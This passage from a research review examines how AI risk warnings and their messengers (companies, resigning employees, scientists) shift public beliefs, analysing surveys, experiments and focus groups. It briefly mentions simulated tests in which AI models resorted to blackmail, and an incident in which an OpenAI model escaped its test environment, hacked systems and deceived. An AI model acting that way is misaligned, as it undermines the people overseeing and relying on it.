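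Menon and Zhang did their fieldwork in March 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, point to systems that can win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted, and to new AI contributions to theoretical physics. People who hear a two-year forecast today have better reasons to take it seriously than people did in 2024, so a repeat of the experiment might produce different results.

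However, the public still expects slower progress than forecasters do. The spring 2026 survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. Years of well-publicised expert predictions had not brought the public's expectations into line with the experts'.

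### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on AI warnings did find some change in beliefs. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American, for three survey experiments between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present-day harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

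The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 6–7% of the scale's length. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where ratings rose by 0.31, or about 3% of its length. This last result was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

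A forecaster who announces a 5% chance of extinction wants to change how likely people think extinction is, but Hoes and Gilardi's capability question doesn't measure that directly. They asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a reader who had learned only that an AI catastrophe was possible could give a higher rating without thinking it any more probable. They noticed the ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact, but their clearest results are still the ones for capability.

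Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, as some critics argue. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was just short of significance after correction, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

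### What a before-and-after study can't show

A 2023 study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that advocates reducing threats to humanity's survival, appeared to find a bigger effect. The group ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction in the next century before and after reading a news article or watching a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

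The study is now mostly of historical interest because of its age and design. It had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing a warning, so nobody can tell how much of the 6.8-point rise came from the warning's content. People who are asked the same question again after watching a video about extinction can guess which answer the researchers want. Others may give a higher number because they have spent ten minutes thinking about the subject for the first time, and a dull text on it might have had the same effect.

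The Observatory's other measure was worse. Participants twice listed events that could cause human extinction. The researchers counted a success whenever someone ranked AI higher the second time or added it to the list, and treated everyone else as showing no effect, including those who ranked AI lower. On this measure, awareness rose in 40% of participants on average. But the method would also have reported 40% if, at random, 40 of every 100 people had moved AI up the list and another 40 had moved it down.

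The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. A reader of the Observatory's summary warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Unless it corrects for this, a study of Prolific users is a poor guide to how Republicans respond.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful study, but its test of warnings has the same weakness. It mainly tested whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, as a system that "thinks" or "decides". Among 718 people, the wording made little or no difference. To check that a text could change views in one sitting, the researchers gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet containing excerpts from an academic overview of catastrophic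 AI risks, a *New York Times* story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

After reading the packet, people saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The evidence favoured a change by about 147,000 to 1 for views of AI's effect on society and by 37 to 1 for safety testing. It favoured no change by 7 to 1 on whether AI will replace human workers, and was inconclusive on whether humans will lose control of AI, a central theme of the packet.

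These factors show how sure we can be that answers changed, but little about how much they changed. The result on safety testing is also less secure than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading. If the later questions tended to produce more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The result on AI's effect on society is more secure because they used a single question both times.

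The packet mixed academics, a famous scientist and an AI company, so nobody can tell which of them persuaded people, or whether it mattered who they were. We also can't learn much from it about how responses differed by party. About 26% of all the participants in Hou and colleagues' research were Republicans or leaned Republican, which would mean only about 25 such people read the packet.

### A lecture at Harvard

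Kestin and Soares studied a much longer warning. Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on the book's argument at Harvard in March 2026. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him that lasted about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. Attendees could answer an anonymous survey before and after the event.

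Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could match across the two surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Most people, 54 of the 89, chose the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The answers came in bands up to 20 points wide, so a change from 42% to 58% would not show up, but one from 59% to 61% would count as a move to the next band.

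The talk had the most effect on people who knew the least about the subject. The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
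| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

All four groups started with similar estimates, so having more room to rise doesn't explain why the newcomers moved further. The best explanation may be that people who already know an argument learn little from hearing it again. The fall in the experts' estimates is based on two people.

The event is almost useless as a guide to the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and their median estimate beforehand was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in a 2023 survey. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed by the talk than those who answered both. The speaker also co-wrote the study. Still, the event is some evidence that people can change their minds about AI risk, since many newcomers in this friendly crowd did so after an hour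 that included counterarguments.

### Do people want to hear about extinction?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. They write for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

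Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among 18–24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to the oldest respondents and to Trump voters. Their appeal to Trump voters is one of the few hints in this research that the *content* of an AI warning may appeal differently to each party.

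Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages failed because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the survey doesn't test them. The weapons messages also raised the prospect of mass death and did better, so an aversion to thinking about death can't fully explain the failure.

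The survey measured which messages people preferred, and a message can rank low and still change beliefs. In a forced choice, one message has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of the danger, though the same people thought immediate harms more likely. So the two results could both be right. A campaigner who wants petition signatures should probably talk about jobs, but a forecaster who wants the public to have an accurate idea of extinction risk has to mention extinction.

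### Does the text matter more than its author?

In all these studies, the messenger either stayed the same or changed along with the text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) kept the text the same and varied who was said to have written it. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as geoengineering research or letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

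Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The label made no significant difference. People who thought an AI had written the message moved 1.04 points less than those who thought a human had (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). Most people believed the label they were given, 94.6% in the AI group and 89.3% in the human group.

The source may still matter. The interval is consistent with an AI label removing nearly a third of the message's average effect. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who hadn't believed the label, the gap grew to 1.8 points and came close to significance. But that comparison is no longer properly random, because they excluded more people from the human group (74) than from the AI group (29), and those who doubted a human had written the message may have been sceptical readers in general.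 Both labels also claimed expertise, the trait most likely to matter, so the experiment didn't compare experts with non-experts.

Gallegos and colleagues found no difference in how Democrats and Republicans responded to the labels. But the researchers had picked topics on which the parties were not yet far apart, to make persuasion easier, and their sample was too small to detect a modest party difference.

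Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess varied the reputation of their invented outlet, 24hr Nation, and found no consistent effect on persuasion. Besides the press awards, they gave the outlet a good or bad score from a service called Media Checkup. They had also tested a claim that it was popular with members of Congress from both parties, and all three had very similar effects on trust. Control groups read about hiking, sauces or mattresses instead of politics, so the researchers could separate the effect of an opinion piece from that of its source.

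In both experiments people read several paragraphs of argument. One of 24hr Nation's articles in favour of banning assault weapons cited a 347% rise in deaths from gun massacres in the decade after an earlier ban ended. The opposing article said that only two of the 19 mass shootings in the decade before the ban involved such rifles. Readers can judge evidence like this to some extent whoever presents it. A forecast of "a 5% chance by 2050" gives them no evidence to judge, so they have to rely on their opinion of the forecaster. We should therefore expect the messenger to matter more for a bare forecast than for an article that explains its reasons. If so, these two experiments understate how much the messenger matters for AI forecasts, and a distrusted forecaster could partly overcome that distrust by explaining their reasoning.

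### Why worry can rise while policy views stay put

People can become more worried without changing what they believe. A text about job losses makes them think about losing their job, and thinking about it makes them feel worse. They change their expectations only if the text convinces them that their previous estimate was wrong. This would explain why Menon and Zhang's respondents became more concerned about unemployment but barely changed their predictions, and why a nearer date made so little difference.

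People's policy views depend on more than how big they think the danger is. Someone newly afraid of losing their job may still think a universal basic income is unaffordable. Warnings can also make people trust a remedy less. Readers in Hou and colleagues' study became both more pessimistic about AI and less confident in safety testing. Some may have concluded that AI companies should stop, and others that testing is a waste of time.

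Party loyalty probably plays a part too. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess found that support for Trump's tariffs went with a belief that international trade was good for American workers' jobs, though they had expected the tariffs' supporters to be sceptical of trade. Many respondents may have been expressing an opinion of Trump. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about regulating AI well before they disagreed about how worrying it was, so a text that changes only how risky AI seems may leave much of the disagreement about regulation in place.

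Agreement can't rise much when nearly everyone already agrees. Before Soares spoke at Harvard, 93% of the matched audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96% did, although the share who agreed *strongly* rose from 73% to 85%.

Finally, the effect on policy support may be real but too small to detect. Suppose a forecast raises worry by 0.15 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of extra worry raises support for a policy by 0.3 standard deviations. Support would then rise by only 0.045 standard deviations. Even with their three forecast groups combined, Menon and Zhang could reliably detect only effects roughly three times as large or larger. An experiment with two equal groups would need roughly 15,000 people to detect an effect this small.

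This problem is worse in experiments that compare messengers, because they look for a difference between two effects. If a scientist raised worry by 0.05 standard deviations more than a company did, the gap in policy support would be 0.015, which no survey of ordinary size could detect. Researchers who want to know which messenger people believe should ask respondents directly how likely they think the predicted outcome is.

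## Are AI companies believed when they warn about their own products?

About a quarter of Americans dismiss AI leaders' warnings as marketing, but most don't. In one set of focus groups, the warnings persuaded liberals but not conservatives. People disagree about what a company gains by calling its own product dangerous. A warning that can only hurt the company is good evidence of danger, but a company that can use the warning to raise money or escape inconvenient rules might say the same about a harmless product.

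Several warnings came from inside AI companies in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". At about the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

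### The case that the warnings are marketing

AI companies need enormous sums from investors, who want to hear that the technology is powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. Communication professor Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation, and that such a machine could presumably also handle everyday tasks like email. He thinks the danger may be real and doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but he argues that talking about the danger helps to sell AI, whether or not the speaker intends it to.

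A warning can also benefit the company that gives it. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* points out that if AI is dangerous, people may conclude that only a few companies can build it safely. Amodei has argued that responsible developers should build the most powerful AI, with strong guardrails, before less careful competitors do. That argument gives investors a reason to fund Anthropic in particular, and the company raised $30 billion from investors in February 2026.

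Another version of the argument concerns regulation. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies fight regulation by drawing attention to future harm, whereas tobacco companies cast doubt on the harm their products were already doing. In 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. Talk of extinction made those problems look small and suggested that only the companies could control their technology. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the wording of an open letter from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

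The order of events doesn't show that the warnings caused her to change course. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction distract the public from present harms, though politicians may be easier to distract. Kayser-Bril has a stronger case about the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, because none of them stopped building and so they gave up nothing by making the call.

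### The case that the warnings are sincere

Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a newsletter article from late 2024, reviewed public statements by the heads of the biggest technology companies and found that nearly all of them played down the danger of extinction from AI. Musk was the only serving head of a giant technology company to say explicitly that AI might wipe out humanity. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. If talk of extinction were good for business, we would expect these companies' leaders to do a lot of it.

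A weakness of this comparison is that the companies have different incentives. Nvidia sells chips to whoever builds AI, and Amazon would survive if its own models were mediocre. A young company like Anthropic has to persuade investors that it is doing something extraordinary, so it may gain from frightening talk that would only harm Amazon.

Obsolete's evidence that the warnings softened as the companies grew is harder to dismiss. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he addressed Congress in 2023, with a valuable company to protect, he listed privacy, children's safety and disinformation among his concerns but didn't mention extinction. In October 2024, Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things might go. If fear attracted customers and investors, both men should have warned more as their companies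 grew. Obsolete concedes that they may have changed their minds. But the loud warnings of 2026, as both companies consider going public, fit Serazio's account better than the quiet of 2024 did.

People who believe the companies' warnings and people who doubt them can both cite the industry's record on regulation. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which Obsolete describes as the first serious American attempt at binding AI safety rules. Obsolete argues that this opposition shows the companies don't want the regulation their warnings might bring, so they take a real risk by giving them. A critic like Kayser-Bril could answer that if a company warns of a mortal danger and then opposes a law against it, it never meant the warning.

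Amodei's call for a slowdown looks more expensive than a general statement of concern, since a slower company has less to sell. But a company that stopped on its own would be far more convincing, because a slowdown that all the leading companies join costs each of them much less and might protect their lead over smaller rivals.

The page *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* on the website for Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an executive's motives have no bearing on how a superhuman machine would behave, and that researchers with nothing to sell were giving the same warning before these companies existed. That is correct, and it shows where the hype argument goes too far. Someone who thinks a company would warn whether or not the danger was real should ignore the warning, but has no reason to conclude that AI is safe. Most people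 can't assess the technical arguments themselves, though, so they still have to decide how much to trust a company's word.

### A little suspicion goes a long way

The two listeners described earlier both started out thinking an AI danger was 5% likely to be real. One was sure that warnings hurt the company, and put the chance of a warning at 80% if the danger was real and 10% if it wasn't. After hearing the warning, this listener thought the danger was 30% likely. The other was sure that warnings were marketing, put the chance of one at 80% either way, and stayed at 5%.

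Most people are presumably unsure whether the company uses warnings as marketing. A listener who thinks there is a 25% chance that it does should expect a false alarm 27.5% of the time (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 80%). The table shows how one warning should affect listeners with different levels of suspicion.

| Suspicion of marketing before the warning | Belief in the danger after it (from 5%) | Suspicion of marketing after it |
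|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 25% | 13% | 66% |
| 50% | 9% | 86% |
| 100% | 5% | 100% |

If a listener thinks there is only a 25% chance that a company uses warnings as marketing, the warning loses two-thirds of its effect. The warning also makes the listener more suspicious, because a company that uses warnings as marketing would give them far more often than a sincere one. A second warning from the same company would then raise this listener's estimate of the risk only from 13% to 17%, which is a problem for companies that have been giving much the same warning since 2023.

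Republicans and Democrats could respond very differently to the same warning if they differed even modestly in how suspicious they were. If a member of one party had 10% suspicion and a member of the other had 50%, they would end up 11 points apart after starting from the same belief.

### Experiments on speaking against one's interest

People can find a speaker more convincing when they expected the speaker to say the opposite. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less.

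*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken examined why this happens. Participants read about a small western town whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some participants learned that he had worked with industrial interests, and others that he had worked with environmental ones. His audience was either company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and people whose businesses depended on tourism.

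The speech persuaded people more when the lawyer's background or his audience had led them to expect the opposite view. When an environmentalist defended the river, participants thought he was sincere but suspected that his loyalties shaped how he saw the facts, which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken called a knowledge bias. When the candidate told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere, which is a reporting bias.

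Critics who call AI warnings marketing are mostly alleging a reporting bias. But a sincere AI executive can still have a knowledge bias. People who found or join AI companies tend to believe, long before they have a product, that AI will be immensely powerful, so it is unsurprising when they warn of immense danger. Coxon insists that his colleagues "earnestly believe" in the danger, which answers the charge of insincerity but not the charge of knowledge bias. By the same reasoning, a warning from Huang, who said he had never worried about AI, would be surprising.

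Whether a warning seems self-serving also depends on its audience. An executive who describes a frightening product may be telling investors what they want to hear, but may also drive customers away. An interview reaches both groups, so listeners can assume the warning was meant for whichever one confirms their view of the executive.

Wood lists nine studies, including Walster's, in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and changed more minds, but she notes that researchers didn't always find this effect. In one 1968 study, a speaker who said just what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them as well as a speaker they knew nothing about.

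The river study's result may not carry over to AI, for two further reasons. First, its participants began with neutral opinions. Wood argues that when a claim is far from what listeners already believe, they may refuse to accept that the facts led the speaker to make it, and look for another explanation. Someone who finds human extinction by computer absurd can easily explain the warning as marketing. Second, the participants knew what the lawyer's interests were, whereas Amodei's listeners disagree about what his are.

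### What Americans make of the warnings

The best available measure of how many people suspect marketing is a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, taken the month Coxon resigned. Landymore reports that 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 60% of Trump's 2024 voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's.

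The poll doesn't support Landymore's conclusion that the public largely believes what the leaders say. People who didn't call the warnings a stunt may have been unsure, or may have thought the leaders were sincere but mistaken. Many could have come to fear AI from films, the news or using it themselves.

The effect of a warning also depends on whether 26% is the share of people who are suspicious or how suspicious each person is. With the probabilities in the table above, if 26% of people were certain that the warnings were marketing and the rest were certain that they weren't, a warning would raise the average belief from 5% to about 23%. If everybody thought there was a 26% chance that the warnings were marketing, it would raise the average to only 13%.

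Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) gives a better sense of how people reason. The firm asked 1,087 adults open-ended questions in March and April and recorded their spoken answers. One question quoted Musk's claim that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. The warning resonated with many of them, but most didn't trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building the thing he warned about. These answers are consistent, since someone can believe a person's warning about a danger and still not trust that person to manage it.

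Slingshot Strategies also found that people's opinions of Musk's chatbot, Grok, depended mostly on what they already thought of Musk. They would probably judge a warning from him the same way. Most respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart.

Anthropic won praise from people in both parties for opposing the government over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some saw the government's blacklisting of the company as proof that it had done the right thing. So a company can apparently gain approval by accepting a visible penalty for its principles. But respondents were judging the company's conduct, and their approval might not extend to its predictions.

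Polls like these can't isolate the effect of a company's name, but a Chinese experiment comes closer. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a study that randomly assigned 635 adults in April 2026 to read a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to an AI company, scientists, the government, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Participants looked at the post for 40 seconds and then rated its credibility and their fear of AI. The data release describes the design but not the findings, which are left to a separate manuscript.

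Even if its findings were clear, the study would provide little evidence about American partisans, and it measured credibility and fear instead of how likely people thought the danger was. With about 106 people per source, it could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.4 standard deviations or more between any two sources. That is more than twice the smallest effect that Menon and Zhang's forecast experiment could reliably detect.

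### Executives against an incident

The most direct American evidence on company warnings and political outlook comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions as they listen to a script. Engagious wanted to find arguments for AI safety rules that would work with both conservatives and liberals.

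Engagious's July script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks from AI because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that make it, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the new script had a sizeable persuasive effect and worked with men and women of both ideologies.

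Conservatives were the harder group to convince, which is surprising because fewer Republicans than Democrats told Pew in February 2026 that they lacked confidence in AI companies. One possible explanation is that a person who trusts Altman may believe him that AI is dangerous, but may also trust him to deal with the danger. Conservatives may also have recognised the warning as the start of an argument for regulation. In both rounds, they were more receptive to specific measures than to the general idea of "more regulation".

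These are only suggestions, because the dial tests weren't an experiment. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to hear about the executives or the incident. It tested the two versions on different rounds of groups, weeks apart. People in a focus group also hear one another's opinions, so their reactions aren't independent. The report gives no scores or group sizes, so we can't tell how large the ideological difference was or whether chance could explain it.

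Engagious also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. In the August script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive before they heard about the incident. The July script named three executives together, so it is impossible to know whether conservatives disliked the warning or one of the men.

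Even a properly randomised version of this comparison wouldn't measure a messenger effect, because an executive's opinion and an account of an escaped model have different content. People can find the incident alarming without trusting Altman, but they can't tell from it how likely a catastrophe is.

In July, participants supported all six safety measures that Engagious tested, such as government testing and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This also limits how much the companies' credibility matters for policy.

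### Are employees more believable than executives?

Resigning to make a point is a greater sacrifice than giving an interview, because the employee loses a salary and any further say in what the company does. Coxon had already left Anthropic when he wrote that the fear inside AI companies "is not a marketing stunt". Yet Serazio puts him in the same category as Amodei, because Coxon's post also told the public that AI is tremendously powerful. Departing staff can have interests of their own, such as shares in the company, a grudge or a book to sell.

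Employees can also vouch for their bosses' sincerity. One told Obsolete, after private conversations with "basically everyone relevant", that worry about extinction was usually genuine. The employee was anonymous, which makes the remark less persuasive.

A single resignation is weaker evidence of danger than it feels, however sincere the person is. If each of a company's 2,000 employees had a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm this year even without any danger, the chance of at least one such resignation would be 86%. If the danger were real and each employee were ten times as likely to resign, at least one resignation would be almost certain. So a listener who put the chance of danger at 5% should raise it to only about 5.7% on hearing that somebody has resigned. Twenty resignations would be much stronger evidence, because the expected number is two if there is no danger and twenty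 if there is. Viral posts usually describe one memorable person and rarely mention how many colleagues stayed.

The polls and focus groups above were about company leaders, so they can't show whether the public believes employees more. Coxon's post would make a good test. An experimenter could show everyone the same sentence from it and truthfully describe its author to some as a former Anthropic researcher and to others as a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the danger. Any difference in belief would come from the resignation.

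## Do scientists and government bodies persuade both parties?

In most experiments, scientists and public agencies have shifted the views of Republicans and Democrats by similar, often small, amounts. Most of that evidence concerns climate change and COVID-19. In an American experiment on AI, a claim was about as persuasive when it cited scientists as when it cited the news. No known experiment shows how each party responds when a scientist or an agency forecasts an AI catastrophe. Scientists who endorse one party's candidate lose a lot of trust among the other party's supporters.

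### Scientists against the news

The American experiment was about AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 adults to a control group or to one of four short texts. The two favourable texts estimated that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. The other two warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland does. In each pair, one text cited scientists and the other cited a news article, and each linked to a real source of that kind.

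Afterwards, people rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5, and the table shows how far each text moved the average from there.

| Text | Citing scientists | Citing the news |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content mattered a great deal but the messenger hardly did, even though people trusted scientists much more than the news media. At the start of the survey, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and its trust in the news media at 47.

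The experiment could have missed a modest messenger effect. Across the two texts, the news was on average about 1 point more persuasive than scientists, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points. So scientists could be up to 4 points more persuasive than the news, which is about a sixth of the 25 points that a typical text moved people.

Brodeur and colleagues also tested whether the messenger mattered for many other outcomes and found an effect on only one. The favourable text made people keener on AI-enabled fridges when it cited scientists. With so many comparisons, we'd expect about one such result by chance. The unfavourable text raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 7.6 points when it cited scientists and by 3.3 when it cited the news. Only the 7.6-point increase is statistically significant, but the difference between the two increases could easily be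 due to chance.

The paper gives no results by party. Brodeur and colleagues planned to compare people who trust scientists with people who don't, which would have been the closest substitute, but left this for future work.

The result may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe. People know that electricity use can be measured, and they can use Ireland as a comparison, but they have no such measurement or comparison for a probability of catastrophe. Brodeur's respondents also had no strong views to defend. They started out close to neutral, and those who read any of the texts rated themselves as less informed about the subject than the control group did. A claim about extinction, by contrast, meets much more resistance.

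The two labels may also have been too similar. Newspapers usually get figures like these from scientists, and many readers of the news version probably assumed that these came from scientists too. However, Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on household heating that varied how knowledgeable and trustworthy its messengers were and also found that only the content mattered.

### When people see little except the endorsement

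Scientists had more influence in studies that told participants which groups supported a proposal. Boston College's *Mobilizing action* describes four such studies by Anandita Sabherwal, Gregg Sparkman and their colleagues, with about 55,000 participants. Two were conjoint experiments, in which people chose between policies or products, such as climate policies, AI policies, electric vehicles and vaccines. The researchers varied whether scientists, ordinary citizens, government bodies and private companies supported or opposed each option. This let them estimate how much each group's support added to the chance that people chose an option.

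Support from scientists and ordinary citizens had more influence than support from government or industry. These two experiments included more than 40,000 choices, according to BSPL, Sabherwal's research group at Princeton. Sparkman says the combined influence of scientists and citizens was consistent across issues and partisans, even when governments and companies were opposed. The team found a similar pattern when people could donate part of a bonus to a data privacy charity, and in a test of Facebook advertisements for energy-saving appliances.

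People may rely more on the messenger when they have little else to judge by, which would explain why Sabherwal's result differs from Brodeur's. Brodeur's respondents read a paragraph of facts and figures, while Sabherwal's saw little about each option except who backed it.

However, these experiments show how much weight people give to each group's verdict, which isn't strictly a messenger effect, because "scientists oppose this policy" and "scientists support this policy" are different claims. They also measured support for solutions, not belief in a danger. A campaigner for AI rules could truthfully say that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and this research suggests that saying so would help. A forecaster couldn't honestly use the same fact to support a forecast, because public opinion is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

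### How consensus messages work

The best-known consensus message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. According to the gateway belief model, hearing this corrects people's idea of how much scientists agree, which then makes them more likely to accept that humans are causing climate change, to worry about climate change and to support action. Landrum and Slater (2020), in *Open questions in scientific consensus messaging research*, note that critics have challenged this model on several grounds, and that researchers hotly dispute how much such messages change public opinion.

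*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024), with a sample of 10,527 people, suggests that the message's effect shrinks at each step. The message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but it raised belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the question, and worry by 0.05. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the correction would be about 12 points and the change in belief about 2. The message did not directly increase support for public action. A stronger version, which added that scientists agree climate change is a *crisis*, worked no better.

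In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) investigated why telling people that scientists agree persuades them when it does. They surveyed 2,545 Americans, who on average thought that 78% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. Only 12% put the figure at 95% or more. A control group of 847 considered five hypothetical levels of agreement, from 50% to 99%. At each level, they stated their own belief in human-caused climate change and rated the scientists' skill and bias. Each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by about a quarter of a point, or roughly 12 points over the whole range.

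As agreement among scientists rose, people also rated the scientists who accept climate change as both more skilled and more biased. This is reasonable, since a field might agree either because the evidence is overwhelming or because its members all lean the same way.

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true and that there is a 20% chance the field is biased. Scientists in a biased field would agree almost unanimously 90% of the time, whether or not the claim were true. Scientists in an honest field would do so 90% of the time if the claim were true and 2% of the time if it were false. When the listener learns that scientists are nearly unanimous, her belief in the claim should rise from 30% to 66%, and her suspicion of bias from 20% to 44%. If she had started with a 60% suspicion of bias, her belief should rise to only 41%, and her suspicion to 83%.

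Orchinik and colleagues estimate that 45% of a consensus message's effect came from changes in how people saw the scientists' skill and bias, mostly their skill. The figure was 40% in a second sample of 521 people but only 9% in a third sample of 1,446. The researchers registered the third study in advance, which is a good reason to take the low figure seriously. All three estimates rest on correlations between people's answers, because researchers can't randomly assign respondents to think that scientists are skilled.

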